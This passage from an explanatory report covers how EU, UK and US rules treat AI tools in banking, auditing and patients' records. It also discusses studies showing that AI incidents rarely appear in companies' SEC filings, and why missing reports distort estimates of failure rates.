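The EU's AI Act sorts systems by use, and most of the tools in the earlier sections fall outside its strict high-risk category. The Digital Omnibus, a law published in July 2026, changed the Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the general disclosure duties still applied from 2 August 2026.

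| Use | Main duty or status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | People must know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Tool that writes research summaries or financial reports | The provider must mark the text as AI-generated in a way software can detect, with an exception for standard editing aids | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for some systems already on sale |
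| System that assesses whether a person is creditworthy | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Record summary tool that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of high-risk systems must manage known risks, state how accurate the system is, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents. The duty to give a disclosure notice is much lighter and, like California's AB 1609, does nothing to make the answers correct.

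Whether a bank's chatbot counts as high-risk can depend on how the bank uses it. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, the high-risk credit category excludes systems used only for customer service, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. This exclusion would no longer apply if the bank let the chatbot help decide who gets a loan. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* describes a further exemption for systems on the high-risk list that only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished.

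The easiest way for companies to show that a high-risk system complies is to follow official European standards, but few exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

### Audits and patients' records

The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in June 2025. The guidance works through an example of an AI tool in an audit and explains what auditors should document about such tools, without adding new requirements. In a review published at the same time, the council found that the six largest firms did not formally measure how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

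This guidance covers the tools that auditors use, not the language models that companies use to draft their accounts. A company's directors remain responsible for its accounts even if a language model drafted them. The auditor looks for material errors regardless of what software produced them, so no one outside the company necessarily tests the drafting tool.

What regulators require of a tool that summarizes patients' records depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device. In 2016, the US Congress excluded some software that supports health professionals from that definition. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations instead of relying mainly on them. A summary with links to the original notes may not meet this condition, because the links don't show what the summary left out.

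The National Health Service in England took a stricter view of AI scribes in its 2025 guidance. It considers a product that only transcribes unlikely to be a medical device, but one that summarises with generative AI probably is. Suppliers need at least Class I status, the lowest-risk class, in which manufacturers generally assess their own products. EU rules usually put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class, which requires an outside assessor. The same summary tool could therefore need an outside assessment in the EU, a self-assessment in England and no device review in the United States.

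### AI incidents in company filings

Regulators and researchers could judge these rules better if they knew how often systems fail. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about material problems, so their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are one place to look. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checks how many publicly known AI incidents appear in those filings.

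The researchers started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed US companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the twelve months after each incident.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
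| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general warnings were often only loosely relevant, and 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the type of harm. The researchers checked their search method by reading all the relevant filings for 40 incidents that had seemed undisclosed, and they found no disclosures they had missed.

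These figures don't show that companies broke the law, since many of the incidents may not have been material. More than three quarters of the incidents involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla or Microsoft, which are so large that a single error would rarely matter to their investors. The study's breakdown by company supports this explanation. Filings disclosed the incident or a legal consequence in only 3 of 254 cases at the five companies with the most incidents, compared with 4 of 53 at the others. The disclosed cases included two with large financial effects, about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business. The sample covers every kind of AI, so it can't show how companies treat language model errors.

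*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies an easier test, checking whether a company's filings cover the type of risk behind an incident. Under the loosest standard, any disclosed AI harm counted as a match, and 26% of incidents still had none. When risks were sorted into seven broad types, 42% had no match. General warnings were more common in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample, but the two studies used different incidents and definitions.

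### What missing reports do to failure rates

Anyone who estimates a failure rate from public incidents needs two further numbers, and companies seldom publish either:

failure rate = public incidents / (number of uses × share of failures that become public)

Newspaper reports alone can't establish how often chatbots make serious errors, because the rate also depends on the number of conversations and the share of errors that become public. Suppose newspapers report ten serious errors by banks' chatbots in a year. If the chatbots had 10 million conversations and one error in 100 became public, they made 1,000 errors, a rate of 0.01%. If they had 1 million conversations and one error in 1,000 became public, they made 10,000 errors, a rate of 1%, which is a hundred times higher.

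Chincholikar and Chawla's figures are not enough to estimate the total number of errors. Only about one incident in 77 appeared in the filings, but multiplying the disclosed incidents by 77 would at best give the number that journalists already knew about. Errors that never became public, such as a refund that a customer didn't know to claim, are missing from both the filings and the database.

Trends in reported failures are unreliable for the same reason. If a new law doubled the share of failures that became public, the count would double even if the systems hadn't changed. A bank also can't tell whether its chatbot's 0.5% error rate is good or bad if no competitor publishes a comparable figure.

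Several groups want more reporting of AI incidents and risks. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a call by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database of AI incidents, and compares it with existing systems for aviation and medical devices. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI risks to existing filings and points to a 2023 rule that gives companies four days to report material cyberattacks. Either change would improve the count of failures, but calculating a failure rate would also require companies to report how often people used each system.

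### Whether sector rules slow useful tools

The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker. The article's author agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and that uncertainty about how to comply was slowing their use. Frequent model updates strengthen this objection to SR 11-7. If a full validation takes six weeks and the vendor replaces its model every four weeks, the bank can never use a version that is both current and validated.

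Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only postponed the problem. This criticism has some merit, because companies have to prepare for rules whose technical standards are still unfinished.

An author in American Banker warns that the danger lies in removing a framework without replacing it. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still deal with the risks when regulators give no guidance. Harker (2026) thinks examiners already have some suitable tools, as he writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to go further and drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix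 Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

State regulators have moved in the same direction. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the state regulators' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners. States supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. A small bank can buy the same chatbot as a large one, but it has fewer people to test it and less power to demand information from the vendor. An examiner's questions may therefore be one of the few outside checks on the chatbot.

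Matching the checks to the possible harm, as the OCC suggests, would answer much of the objection about delay. A chatbot that only quotes a fee list could go back into use after a short test of each new version, while one that can move money would need a fuller review. But as long as the framework only lists what banks "may" do, a cautious bank still has to guess how much testing will satisfy its examiner, which is much the same uncertainty banks complained about under SR 11-7.
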